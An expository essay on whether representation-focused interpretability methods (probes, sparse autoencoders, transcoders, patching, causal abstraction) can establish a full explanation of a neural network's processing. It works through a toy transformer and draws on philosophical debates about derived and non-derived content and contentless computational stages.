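# Whether representation-focused interpretability can establish that a network's processing is fully explained

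## What representation-focused interpretability does, and what a full explanation would require

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set during training, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Interpretability is the study of what such a network has learned and why it behaves as it does. Much of this research focuses on representations. Researchers examine the numbers that a network computes while processing an input and try to work out what they stand for, such as the subject of a sentence or the tone of a review. They then combine these findings into an account of how the network gets from input to output.

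Representation-focused interpretability might be unable to show that it has fully explained a network's processing, for two reasons. Its tools might be too weak. Less obviously, some of the steps a network needs may not represent anything, in which case a search for representations would miss them. Judging this second possibility requires some idea of how the tools work and what a complete explanation would have to contain.

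### A network small enough to check by hand

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer in turn reads these numbers and adds to them. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare the stream to a shared memory because layers add to its contents rather than overwrite them. Within each layer, attention moves information from one token's list to another's, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each list separately.

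Take a made-up transformer with a single layer, whose task is to judge whether a two-word phrase is favourable. It keeps three numbers per word: one for negation, one for pleasantness, and a third that is always 1. "Not" starts as (1, 0, 1), "very" as (0, 0, 1) and "good" as (0, 2, 1). In the attention part, query and key weights score every word so far and so determine where information comes from. The toy's scores come out equal, so "good" draws half of its incoming information from each of the two words. Value and output weights determine what travels; here they take the negation number, double it and drop the rest. For "not good", attention therefore adds ½ × 2 × 1 + ½ × 2 × 0 = 1 to the first number at "good". The MLP has one neuron, with the value

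n = max(0, 2 × negation + pleasantness − 2 × third number),

and it adds −2n to the pleasantness number. The sign of that number at the end is the verdict.

| Residual stream at "good" | "not good" | "very good" |
|---|---|---|
| at the start | (0, 2, 1) | (0, 2, 1) |
| after attention | (1, 2, 1) | (0, 2, 1) |
| after the MLP (n = 2 and n = 0) | (1, −2, 1) | (0, 2, 1) |
| verdict | unfavourable | favourable |

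The numbers in the table are activations, which the network computes for each phrase. The multipliers in the formulas are weights, which stay the same for every phrase. In a real model, the list of activations is far longer and nobody has labelled it. A property also need not have its own number. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that nothing in the residual stream singles out the individual numbers, so a property may lie along any direction, meaning a weighted mixture of them.

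### Reading activations and changing them

The simplest tool is the probe. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations at one place, labels each input with the property of interest, and trains a small classifier, usually linear, to predict the label from the activations. A probe for negation, trained on the toy model's activations after attention, can classify every phrase correctly using only the first number. High accuracy is harder to interpret on real models, because a flexible classifier can learn almost any labelling. Researchers therefore train a second probe on random labels and report the difference between the two accuracies, which they call selectivity. Even high selectivity doesn't show whether later layers use the information the probe detects.

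A probe also finds only the property that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It takes an activation list h and computes from it a much longer list z, whose entries are the strengths of candidate features. From z it rebuilds the original as D(z), a sum of dictionary directions in which each direction counts according to its feature's strength. Training minimises, on average over a large body of text,

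L = ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises a poor copy. The second adds up the sizes of the strengths, weighted by the constant λ, so training favours copies that need few features at a time. The sum is used instead of a count of active features because a count changes in jumps and gives training no slope to follow. The autoencoder could lower the sum without using fewer features by shrinking every strength and lengthening every dictionary direction to compensate, so designers usually fix the length of each direction at 1. After training, a researcher or another model looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and names the feature.

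An autoencoder describes a state and leaves aside the step that produced it. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP, h_in, computes feature strengths z from it, and predicts the MLP's output, h_out:

L = ‖h_out − (W_out z + b_out)‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

Here W_out holds the direction that each feature writes, and b_out is a fixed list of numbers added every time. In the cross-layer version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) present in *Circuit Tracing*, a feature reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a replacement model, in which researchers can trace how one feature feeds another and draw the result as a graph. For a single chosen prompt, they also freeze the attention patterns and the factors by which the network rescales its activations, and they add the remaining error back in. The adjusted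 model then reproduces every activation of the original on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it doesn't show that the two models use the same mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms may differ, and they test for what they call mechanistic faithfulness by perturbing both models in the same way and comparing the effects.

Disturbing the network is the business of activation patching. The researcher picks some components S, replaces their activations during a run with reference values, lets the rest of the computation go on as usual, and compares a score M of the output:

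effect of S = M(normal run) − M(run with S replaced).

The reference values often come from a run on a different input. In the toy, suppose someone takes the negation number that "very good" has after attention, which is 0, and puts it into the run on "not good". The neuron drops to 0 and the final pleasantness number is 2 where it was −2, an effect of −4. Ablation is the same operation with zero or an average as the reference value. Amnesic probing joins this to the probe: given the probe's direction w, it removes from each activation the part that lies along w,

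h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

and checks whether behaviour suffers. With w = (1, 0, 0) the toy's (1, 2, 1) becomes (0, 2, 1), and the network calls "not good" favourable. Had behaviour stayed the same, little would follow, because a second pathway might carry the same information.

Causal abstraction extends this style of test from single components to a whole algorithm. Let L be the network and H a simpler algorithm that supposedly describes it. One map, τ, translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and another, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, require that

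τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers: intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm, and the answer must be the same. Their worked example is a network with four inputs, two rows of four hidden units and one output. The algorithm checks whether the first two inputs match, whether the last two match, and whether those two answers agree. Its two intermediate variables correspond to pairs of units in the first hidden row. Nothing in it corresponds to the second hidden row, although everything that reaches the output passes through there. The abstraction is exact all the same, since ignoring some distinctions is what abstraction is for.

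### A working definition, and four claims

Many researchers who use these tools share a working definition of representation, whether or not they state it. A state represents a property if one can decode the property from the state and if altering the state changes behaviour accordingly. Barez and colleagues include both conditions in their definition of a feature, which must be predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. This definition is among the more demanding in ordinary use. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways in which neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers speak of representations into three levels: states that carry information, states that carry it in a useful or usable form, and states that the system actually uses. Some philosophers require more. Under the criteria Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023, a state must carry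 information about the property, be used by the system, and be capable of getting the property wrong. Geiger and colleagues adopt all three criteria, while *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the last.

The word "accordingly" matters in this definition. Setting the toy's negation number to 0 makes the network treat "not good" like "very good", which is what we would expect if the number stood for negation. Setting the third number to 0 also changes the network's behaviour, but that change doesn't correspond to any property of the phrase.

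Results in this area can support claims of very different strength. A good probe supports the claim that a property is present in the activations. Showing that the network uses the property requires an intervention. Showing the property's causal role requires more evidence, because it involves what produces the state, which later steps use it and how. A causal abstraction that passes its tests can provide that evidence. A full explanation of the processing makes the further claim that nothing else matters for the behaviour, which none of these claims implies.

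In the toy example, an account of the network's processing can be correct but incomplete. Suppose a researcher finds the negation and pleasantness numbers with probes, confirms by patching that the network uses both, and correctly reports that the neuron reverses pleasantness when negation is present. This account omits the third number, which also affects the verdict. When the input is "very good", setting the third number at "good" to 0 before the MLP runs gives the neuron a value of 2, which lowers pleasantness from 2 to −2 and flips the verdict.

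Barez and colleagues propose ways to measure completeness. To calculate one of them, loss recovery, researchers replace activations with an autoencoder's or transcoder's reconstruction and measure how much of the performance lost under ablation is restored. Another measure is the share of inputs on which the identified components have a noticeable effect. They report that a circuit (a part of the network that supposedly produces a behaviour) typically explains 60–80% of the variance in that behaviour. Such scores are useful, but they measure how much of the behaviour survives a substitution, and a reconstruction could preserve behaviour perfectly even if nobody understood what some part of it did.

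Any claim of completeness also needs a stated scope. Barez and colleagues want researchers to begin by specifying the model, the layers, the behaviour and a set of test inputs for it. For example, the claim that the toy reverses pleasantness under negation is correct for phrases that end in "good" but wrong for "not bad". With "bad", whose starting list is (0, −2, 1), the neuron stays at 0 under negation and the verdict remains unfavourable. The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues have a narrower scope, since each describes the computation on one prompt. A researcher's claim that nothing else matters should therefore be read as applying only to the specified behaviour and inputs. The claim should also state its level of detail, as the missing hidden row in Geiger and colleagues' example shows.

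### Four ways to miss a stage

Here, a stage is a step between input and output that the output causally depends on. An analysis of representations could miss a stage for at least four reasons, which call for different remedies.

(a) The state may be the same on every input, like the toy's third number. Baker and colleagues note that on the loosest of their three levels, any non-constant function of the data counts as a representation of it. A constant state fails even that test, though a theory that does not start from information might still give it content. The usual tools are poorly suited to detecting such a state. A probe has no variation to learn from. A transcoder can put whatever an MLP writes on every input into the fixed list b_out, where no feature stands for it. Patching from another input replaces a 1 with a 1, and so does ablation to the average, so a circuit can pass such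 a test perfectly with the third number left out. The dependence shows up only when the state is set to a value the network does not normally produce, such as zero, and the damage could then come either from removing something the network needed or from giving it an unfamiliar value. Whether a state is constant also depends on the scope. If every phrase under study began with "not", the negation number would be constant as well.

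(b) The processing may depend on an operation that the weights carry out and that no state describes. The toy model reverses pleasantness under negation, yet no number in its residual stream represents "reverse if negated". The rule exists only in how the weights combine the numbers. Weights may encode things too, and *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) counts weight matrices among what it calls statistical encodings, but this does not help probes and autoencoders, which take activations as their input. Transcoders do better, because each feature pairs a pattern to detect with an output to write, but they leave out attention. Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by attending to the word that followed "Aunt" the first time. With attention patterns frozen, the graph of Ameisen and colleagues shows information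 flowing from "Sally" to the prediction but not why the model attended to that word, which they concede is the interesting part. Some researchers have begun to change the unit of description instead. A method that Barez and colleagues discuss, the sparse mixture of linear transforms, replaces an MLP with a set of learned operations, so the basic unit is something like "add 3" or "rotate" rather than a feature.

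(c) The state may have content that the method cannot detect. A linear probe may be unable to extract it. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose output contains information about which object a person is looking at, but in a form that needs much further processing. The content may also correspond to no concept that people have a word for, or have no entry in an autoencoder's dictionary. Or it may depend on a feature being inactive, which a graph of active features does not show. Ameisen and colleagues collect what their transcoders fail to reconstruct in "error nodes", which influence other parts of the graph but have no inputs and no interpretation.

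These are all failures of detection, which do not show that content is absent. Barez and colleagues list inferring "not encoded" from low probe accuracy among the misuses of probing. Brain scans present the same problem because, as Baker and colleagues remark, a signal may be too local or too brief for the scanner to detect. An error node is therefore not evidence either way about whether a stage has content, since undetected content and a step that represents nothing could leave the same gap in the reconstruction.

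(d) The state may carry information about something without representing it, on a theory stricter than the working definition. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) observes that smoke is a reliable sign of fire but does not meaningfully represent it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* makes the same point with mutual information, a measure of how strongly two quantities depend on each other statistically. A system can have high mutual information with a variable in its environment and still have no state that represents the variable, if representing requires later steps to be sensitive to what the state is about. The tools may well find such a stage, but it would be a mistake to list it as a representation and suppose that this explains what it does. For example, the toy's neuron is 2 for "not good" and 0 for "very good", so a probe can decode negation from it, and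 setting it to 0 makes the network treat "not good" like "very good". By the working definition, the neuron represents negation. On a stricter theory, it might count as a switch that negation happens to operate, and no further probing or patching would settle which description is right.

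## The debate over derived and non-derived content, and what it implies for individual stages

Whether the toy's neuron represents negation, or is only a switch that negation operates, depends on what it takes for a state to have content. Since about 2001, philosophers of mind have debated the related question of what kind of content a process needs to count as thinking, remembering or perceiving, and how much of the process needs it. The second part of that question matters for interpretability because the debate offers several reasons not to infer, from finding content in some of a network's states, that the remaining states have it too.

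### Where content comes from

A red octagon at a road junction means "stop" because people agreed that it would, and they could have agreed on a blue triangle instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the octagon and the sign "%" as examples of derived meaning. A person who sees a tree is in a perceptual state with non-derived content. The state is about the tree, although nobody ever agreed that this pattern of brain activity should stand for trees.

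Rowlands (2009), in *Extended cognition and the mark of the cognitive*, says derived content can come from social convention, as with the octagon, or from the content of a person's other representations. Someone who ties a knot in a handkerchief as a reminder to ring the dentist gives the knot a meaning through a private intention, without any convention. Rowlands adds that the first source may reduce to the second, because following a convention arguably also takes intentions.

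Non-derived content can still be explained. It may come from the state's history or from the information the state carries, but not from other content. Rowlands therefore dislikes the common label "intrinsic content" and repeats the philosopher Fred Dretske's quip that one might as well talk of an intrinsic grandmother.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa report in their encyclopedia entry that no explanation of how non-derived content arises is generally accepted. Dretske proposed that a state means a property if its function in the system is to indicate that property, while others appeal to causal laws or to natural selection. Every such theory has to allow for mistakes. If dogs usually cause a certain state and foxes sometimes cause it in poor light, the theory must explain why the state means "dog", so that the fox produces an error, and not "dog or badly lit fox", which would make the state accurate.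 Adams and Aizawa also put non-derived content at the centre of the dispute described next.

### How much of a mental state has to have content

In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can extend beyond the head. They described two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers held that the notebook entry does the same job for Otto as memory does for Inga, and is therefore one of his beliefs.

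Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, replied that such a claim needs a mark of the cognitive, meaning a test for which processes count as cognitive. They proposed two necessary conditions. Cognitive states must involve non-derived content, and cognitive processes must work through the right kind of causal mechanism. A program that conversed by looking up every reply in a stored list would fail the second condition. Inga's memory satisfies the first condition, but Otto's notes do not, because ink marks get their meaning from the conventions of English.

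The word "involve" is deliberately loose. Adams and Aizawa concede that they don't know how far each state of each cognitive process must have non-derived content. Thinking might run on a language in the brain, and that language might include punctuation marks and brackets, which affect the processing without standing for anything. In arithmetic, for example, 2 × (3 + 4) is 14 and (2 × 3) + 4 is 10, though no bracket stands for a number. Adams and Aizawa also allow their condition to be met by a system whose content is spread over its whole state, so that the system as a whole has the content that roses are red but no part of it has any content of its own. They don't believe that minds are like this.

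Adams and Aizawa went a little further in a footnote to *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, a later reply to Clark. They consider the view that a cognitive state is the total state of a computer such as a Turing machine, an idealised device whose head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols, while switching among a fixed set of internal states. On that view, they remark, at least some of the head's states represent nothing. A simple example is a machine that adds one to a number written as a row of strokes. In state S0, its head moves right past each stroke, and at the first blank it writes one more stroke and stops. S0 is the same whatever the number is, yet the machine could not add one without it. Somebody might answer that S0 represents the instruction "keep going", so whether S0 has content depends on the theory of content in use.

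Richard Menary thought that the looseness of Adams and Aizawa's position hid a confusion. *The holy grail of cognitivism* (Menary 2010) separates a weak view, that cognition involves processing representations, from a strong one, that all cognition involves processing representations with non-derived content. Menary points out that even the strong view is ambiguous. A process that used both non-derived and conventional representations would satisfy it, so Otto's use of his notebook might qualify. Elsewhere Adams and Aizawa make the stricter demand that cognitive content must be non-derived. Menary says in a footnote that he doesn't take talk of full stops in the language of thought seriously, so he does not address the part of their concession that bears most directly on contentless stages.

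The ambiguity is easier to see in symbols. Let a process have stages s₁, …, sₙ, and let C(s) mean that stage s has non-derived content. The statement that the process involves non-derived content could then mean either of two things:

C(sᵢ) for at least one i, or C(sᵢ) for every i.

Adams and Aizawa use their condition to exclude processes in which nothing has non-derived content, and the first reading is enough for that. They explicitly reject the even stronger idea that a cognitive state must consist entirely of parts that have content.

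Adams and Aizawa do argue for content at several successive levels in one case, that of parsing, or recovering a sentence's structure. Some psychologists of language regard parsing as a purely formal process. Adams and Aizawa answer that a listener's language system has to guess which speech sounds occurred and then which grammatical structure the words have, and that a guess must have content. They cite the sentence "The horse raced past the barn fell". Most people settle on a complete structure after hearing the first six words, then have to revise it when they hear "fell". This is decent evidence that each level of parsing produces something with content, but it does not show whether the operations leading up to each guess also have content.

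### Content that depends on other content

Clark's main objection concerned people who reason by picturing Euler circles, the overlapping circles that show how two sets are related. By convention, the overlap stands for the members the sets share. A mental picture of the circles seems to inherit this conventional meaning, and picturing them is plainly a way of thinking, so derived content appears to have a place in cognition.

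Adams and Aizawa answer by separating the drawing from the mental image. Convention explains the drawing's meaning, but the image may get its content however an image of a tree does. Perhaps nobody could have pictured the circles with this meaning before the convention existed, but they regard that as a fact about history. Nobody had mental images of cars before cars were invented either, and we don't conclude that thoughts about cars have derived content. They also give a reason to doubt that convention fixes the content of brain states. A community can make a white flag mean surrender only if it can pick out white flags. Nobody can pick out the neurons that carry a particular thought, so nobody can agree on what those neurons will mean. Adams and Aizawa admit that future science might remove this obstacle.

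The car analogy is persuasive, but it doesn't explain how the image gets its content, and Menary challenges Adams and Aizawa on this. In his view, what matters is that a person who reasons with the pictured circles does so according to their public meaning. He adds that no naturalistic theory has explained how a brain state could come to mean that π is the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter. He also cites the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, in whose model of arithmetic people combine an evolved, approximate sense of quantity with number symbols learned from their culture. Adams and Aizawa grant that a derived and a non-derived representation can have the same content and differ only in how they got it. Menary asks why the origin should then decide whether a representation belongs to a mind. If someone thinks that the Harbour Bridge looks beautiful this morning and then says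 so aloud, the thought and the sentence have the same content.

Rowlands tries a different defence of the extended mind. He accepts the demand for a mark of the cognitive, includes non-derived content in it, and argues that some processes outside the head still qualify. On his account a process is cognitive if

1. it manipulates and transforms structures that carry information;
2. its proper function (what its history makes it supposed to do) is to make available, to the subject or to later processing, information that was not available before;
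3. it does this by producing a representational state in the subject, and that state has non-derived content;
4. it belongs to the subject of that state.

Rowlands first states the conditions with "if and only if", but then explains that he offers them as sufficient and suspects that they are not necessary.

He draws the first three from ordinary cognitive science, using David Marr's theory of vision as his example. In Marr's theory, seeing starts with the retinal image, a pattern of light intensities. The visual system turns this image into a raw primal sketch, which adds information about edges and textures. It then groups these by nearness, similarity and so on to form the full primal sketch, which contains larger shapes and regions. Finally, it uses the full primal sketch to produce the 2½-D sketch, which describes the visible surfaces from the viewer's position and completes the perceptual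 part of the process.

The content of the 2½-D sketch comes from the full primal sketch, which is itself a representation, so by Rowlands's definition it should count as derived. Rowlands responds to this difficulty by assessing derivation for the whole stream of processing. Each sketch gets its content from the one before, but none gets it from representations outside the stream, so the content of the stream as a whole counts as non-derived.

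This solves the problem, but it makes whether content is derived depend on where the stream begins. If we treated the final step as a stream of its own, the 2½-D sketch would have derived content, although nothing in the visual system would have changed. Rowlands gives no rule for deciding where a stream begins.

On Rowlands's account, the retinal image carries information but cannot be wrong, because it is just the effect of whatever light reached the eye. The raw primal sketch amounts to a guess about the surroundings that produced the image, so it can be wrong. For this reason, Rowlands counts the states after the retinal image as representations. His model case of a cognitive process therefore starts from a state that makes no claim about the world, although everything later depends on it.

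### Doubts about using representation as a test

Some philosophers think that the search for a test of this kind was a mistake. Ramsey (2015), in *Must Cognition Be Representational?*, gives three reasons against defining cognition by representation. The definition excludes explanations without representations before anyone has tested them. It also makes the claim that the mind works by means of representations true by definition, when that claim is supposed to be an empirical discovery. And it encourages people to call almost anything a representation. Ramsey's example of this last problem is connectionist models, which are early neural networks. Their units clearly matter to the processing, but he sees no good reason to say that they represent anything. He suspects that researchers say so partly because a model without representations would not count as a model of cognition.

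Ramsey does not deny that minds use representations. He compares representation with consciousness, which philosophers once treated as essential to everything mental. Once researchers gave up that definition, they could study unconscious memory and perception as parts of psychology. He would prefer to define cognitive science by what it tries to explain, such as learning and memory, much as geology is the study of rocks and mountains whatever theories geologists adopt.

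His second reason applies with some force to interpretability. If a researcher counts only operations on representations as a network's processing, then the claim that an inventory of representations covers all the processing is true by definition. No experiment on the network could count against it, even though the excluded steps would still affect the output.

Rowlands later argued in *Arguing about representation* (2017) that the question of whether cognition requires representations is in all likelihood spurious. There may be no fact about whether a given item is a representation, he says, but even if there is one, trying to establish whether cognition requires representations has no practical or theoretical use. Hutto and Myin (2018) disagree, arguing that the answer determines which theoretical framework the sciences of the mind should adopt, so the dispute can't be merely verbal.

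In *Why can't we say what cognition is*, Marco Facchin doubts that anyone can supply a mark of the cognitive at present. He argues that everyday intuition won't provide one because people's intuitions differ. In one survey, 44% of Swiss respondents thought robots are genuinely intelligent and 56% thought they are not. Cognitive science can't provide one yet either, because its rival traditions rely on implicit definitions that contradict each other. Evidence doesn't settle the matter, since researchers can describe textbook non-representational systems in representational terms and can redescribe textbook representations without those terms. Both sides can therefore, in good faith, take the same result to support their own view.

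Facchin finds this problem in simple models as well as in brains. People still disagree about whether a simple model represents anything, even though its workings are open to inspection. Being able to read every activation in a neural network may therefore not settle whether the network represents anything.

### From a whole process to its stages

These philosophers were mostly writing about people and their tools. The conclusions below about the stages of a trained network are inferences from their arguments, and the philosophers should not be held to them.

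If a network's processing satisfies Adams and Aizawa's condition, we can conclude at most that C(sᵢ) holds for some stage. If it satisfies Rowlands's third condition, we can conclude that the process results in a representational state, roughly C(sₙ). Neither conclusion implies that C holds at every stage, and the retinal image is a counterexample to inferring C(s₁) from C(sₙ). A researcher who finds a clear negation feature in one layer and a clear sentiment feature in the last has good evidence about those two states, but satisfying either criterion adds no evidence about the layers in between.

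An intermediate stage can have the function of helping to produce a representation without sharing that representation's content or having any of its own. Rowlands's example of a telescope supports this. The telescope's mirrors transform one image into another, and their function is to make new information available, such as the present tilt of Saturn's rings. Together with processes in the observer, they lead to a visual experience with non-derived content. Rowlands therefore accepts that what happens inside the telescope satisfies his first three conditions. He excludes it with the fourth, because the process doesn't belong to the observer in the right way. He doesn't need to suppose that the image in the mirror is a guess about Saturn that could be mistaken.

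Clark makes the related point that a part of a cognitive system need not have the properties of the whole system. Adams and Aizawa had mocked him with a joke about a pencil that thinks because it is coupled to a mathematician. Clark replies with the example of a single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex. It would be absurd to say that the neuron thinks there is a spiral in front of the monkey, but nobody concludes from this that the neuron plays no part in the monkey's seeing the spiral.

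A stricter definition of cognition would not help. If philosophers agreed that every stage of a cognitive process must have content, a stage of a network that had none would fall outside the network's "cognition", but the output would depend on it just as much. Adams and Aizawa's discussion of the video game Tetris provides an example. A player can rotate a falling block in imagination or press a button to rotate it on the screen. The imagined block is a representation, whereas the block on the screen, they say, is not, since it is the thing the player is trying to fit. They exclude the on-screen rotation from the player's cognition, but anyone explaining where the block landed would have to mention it.

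The Tetris case also helps correct the converse mistake of treating derived content as no content. Adams and Aizawa deny that either Otto's notebook or the block on the screen is part of a mind, the notebook because its content has the wrong origin and the block because it has no content. Unlike the block, the notebook entry has a meaning that a person can discover by reading it, and it can be out of date if the museum moves.

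| State | Content | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Inga's memory of the address | non-derived | Inga reaching the museum |
| the address in Otto's notebook | derived from convention | Otto reaching the museum |
| Marr's 2½-D sketch | comes from earlier sketches; non-derived for the stream, according to Rowlands | recognising objects |
| retinal image | carries information but cannot be wrong, according to Rowlands | all the later sketches |
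| block on the Tetris screen | none, according to Adams and Aizawa | where the block lands |
| Turing machine's head in S0 | none, on the view in Adams and Aizawa's footnote | the new tally |

Probes and ablations can hardly distinguish the first two rows, because neither method tests how a state came to have its content. If Menary is right that the content is the same whatever its origin, this limitation doesn't matter. An interpretability researcher could still find a network state whose content is merely derived. The bottom rows threaten completeness because a correct description of those states would say they represent little or nothing, even though the result depended on them.

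To show that every stage of a network has content, a researcher would have to check each one. The list of stages to check has to come from tests of what the output depends on, because a list of states already known to have content would leave out any stage that lacks it.

### Whose content is it in a language model?

Several authors have asked whether a language model's internal states have non-derived content, meaning content of their own, or only the content people read into them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theories of content imply that the designer of a genuinely thinking computer would have to give some of its internal components, though not necessarily all, non-derived content through purely physical conditions. This requirement doesn't rule out a thinking machine.

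Coelho Mollo and Millière give the most direct positive answer in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), where they argue that some models' internal states can have meaning that doesn't depend on an interpreter. They say such meaning first requires a natural relation between the state and the things it is about. The explanation must also start from states and processes that have no meaning, because it would otherwise be circular. For the debate about contentless stages, this implies that content has to arise somewhere from things without content. It doesn't establish whether those things lie inside the network, in its training or in the world around it.

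*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that a theory that bases content on biological evolution has difficulty with a system that never evolved. The paper considers Donald Davidson's thought experiment about Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being that lightning produces by accident in a swamp. Swampman has no history, so at first its states have no functions derived from one. The philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that these states would lack settled content at first, but he thinks they could acquire it through feedback and learning. Training could give a network's states content in the same way. If so, a state's content depends partly on what the system has learned to do with it, and a researcher would need to know about later stages, and perhaps about training, to interpret the state correctly.

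*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that some states of language models can have truth-conditions, and so can be true or false, but doubts that these states guide behaviour consistently enough across prompts to be beliefs. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) questions the assumption that only minds have non-derived content, and the related practice of judging language models by theories made for mental states. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) uses a broader notion of derived content than Rowlands does, one that includes whatever users and other outsiders attribute to a system. Following Chalmers, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that a network might represent objects, properties, relations or whole propositions, and that calling all of them "features" hides the differences.

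The positive claims here concern some states of some models, so they don't support the claim that every stage has content. Even for the states that do have content, the criteria philosophers devised for people don't clearly establish whether it is derived. A language model starts from text, and text has its meaning by convention. Suppose one of the model's activations stands for negation because the word "not" does. On Rowlands's definition, the activation's content seems to derive from something outside the stream. On Adams and Aizawa's account of the Euler circles, the model's dependence on English may be only historical, like our dependence on the invention of the car, and the content could still be non-derived. Neither text settles which description fits, and the answer wouldn't change anything a researcher would measure in the network.

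Networks also lack the obstacle that Adams and Aizawa saw to giving brain states a meaning by agreement, since anyone can pick out a particular activation and stipulate what it stands for. If that were enough to give the activation content, the content would come from the interpreter. Adams and Aizawa argue that not all content can work this way. They are responding to Daniel Dennett, who at times suggests that you have a thought when somebody else takes a certain stance towards you. If Mike's thoughts get their content from Ike's interpretation, they reply, then Ike's thoughts need content too, and so do the thoughts of whoever interprets Ike, so there must be some content that no interpreter conferred.

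Assigning content by announcement is too easy. The toy model's third number is always 1. A researcher could declare that it stands for "a word is present here", and every number in the toy's residual stream would then have a label. The label would be true on every input, but it would not explain why the neuron's formula subtracts twice this number, or why the verdict depends on it. To explain that, the researcher has to look at the arithmetic and see that the subtraction keeps the neuron at zero when a pleasant word appears without negation.

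## Whether a causally necessary stage can lack content

Labelling the toy's third number did not explain what that number does in the arithmetic. More generally, Ramsey (2007) argues that anyone who calls an internal state a representation must explain how the state works as one. He calls this the job description challenge in *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of *Representation Reconsidered*.

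Ramsey says that a researcher who calls a state a representation, but describes only what switches it on and what it switches on in turn, has described a "mere causal relay". The current in a doorbell's wire is a relay. It flows when somebody presses the button, and it makes the bell ring. We can understand why the bell rang without knowing what the current is about.

Meeting the challenge requires explaining how a state serves as a representation, as well as where its content comes from. A compass needle is about magnetic north because its position depends on magnetic north, but it serves as a representation by informing a traveller who reads it. Someone could know the first fact without knowing the second. A brain or a network has no traveller inside, so the theorist has to find some process in which it matters that the state is about something. Ramsey sees two ways to fail. A theorist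 may leave an unexplained reader inside the system, or may explain representation in mechanical terms so broad that they fit almost any cause. He thinks the second failure is already common. An explanation of a mental ability without representations would presumably mention internal states that respond to particular inputs, but many researchers would call those states representations too, so such an explanation becomes almost inconceivable.

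Ramsey believes that some theories pass, mainly older ones in which a program manipulates symbols and some of its structures work like maps. He thinks neural networks mostly fail. He decides cases by asking whether we would naturally recognise a state's job as representing, which he admits involves a judgement call. Facchin presents evidence that people's intuitions about the mind conflict, which makes this a weak point in Ramsey's argument. Ramsey's objection doesn't depend entirely on intuition, though. He imagines a "representational theory of disease" whose representations turn out to be viruses and bacteria. The theory would explain illness well, but only because of what viruses and bacteria do, and calling them representations would add nothing.

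### Computation without content

In 1975 the philosopher Jerry Fodor coined the slogan "no computation without representation", which implies that every stage of a computation has content simply because it is part of one. Gualtiero Piccinini has argued against this view. He holds that we can identify the computation a machine performs from the kinds of state it distinguishes and the rules by which it turns some into others, without knowing what the states stand for or whether they stand for anything. For example, a Turing machine that adds a stroke to a row performs the same computation whether the strokes represent sheep, days or nothing.

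One objection is that the same device can seem to compute different things depending on how we read its states. Suppose an electronic gate's output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If high stands for "true", the gate computes "and". If low stands for "true", it computes "or", since the output is then true whenever at least one input is. Oron Shagrir and others therefore appeal to content to settle which computation a system performs. But the rule about voltages is the same on both readings, and it is enough to predict what the gate will do when somebody changes an input. We may need content to choose between the names "and" and "or", but the gate would work the same way without it.

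Knoll's doctoral dissertation, *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science* (University of Maryland, 2015), follows Piccinini and asks which mental processes we can explain without content. His answer depends on how far a process is sealed off from the rest of the mind. Early perception is largely sealed off, which is why two lines can still look unequal after you have measured them and found them equal. Knoll argues that scientists can explain many such processes by identifying each state by its place in the computation. Other processes can be revised by almost anything else the person knows, and for these he thinks scientists need content to identify a state and to predict how it would behave in different circumstances. He includes the processing of speech sounds among the cases that need content.

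This seems to conflict with Rowlands, who treated the early sketches in Marr's theory of vision as guesses that could be wrong. But Knoll allows that an early perceptual state might have content that helps to explain how we recognise objects, even if that content plays no part in explaining another visual process that uses the same state. So a stage may lack content, or its content may be irrelevant to the explanation at hand, and a list of contents would fail to explain the stage in either case.

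### Rules that no state expresses

In the 1970s Daniel Dennett reported that the designer of a chess program had said a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. The program contained many explicit representations, but none meant anything like "get the queen out early". The tendency came from the way the rest of the program worked.

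A chess program that scores positions higher when its pieces can reach more squares will tend to bring its queen out early, because a queen can reach no squares at the start of a game and up to 27 from the middle of an empty board. The scoring rule doesn't mention queens or openings. A researcher who searched the program for a state meaning "queen out early" would find none, because none exists. If the program were a neural network, a probe might still predict early queen moves from its activations. That wouldn't show that the network uses a rule about bringing the queen out early, because the activations contain the position, and the position largely determines the move.

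The queen habit is a pattern in the program's behaviour, so it isn't a contentless stage. The toy model's rule of reversing pleasantness under negation comes closer, because one step carries it out. Some philosophers would say that the model represents this rule implicitly. Ramsey thinks this standard for representation is too easy to meet, since any arrangement responsible for what a system does would meet it.

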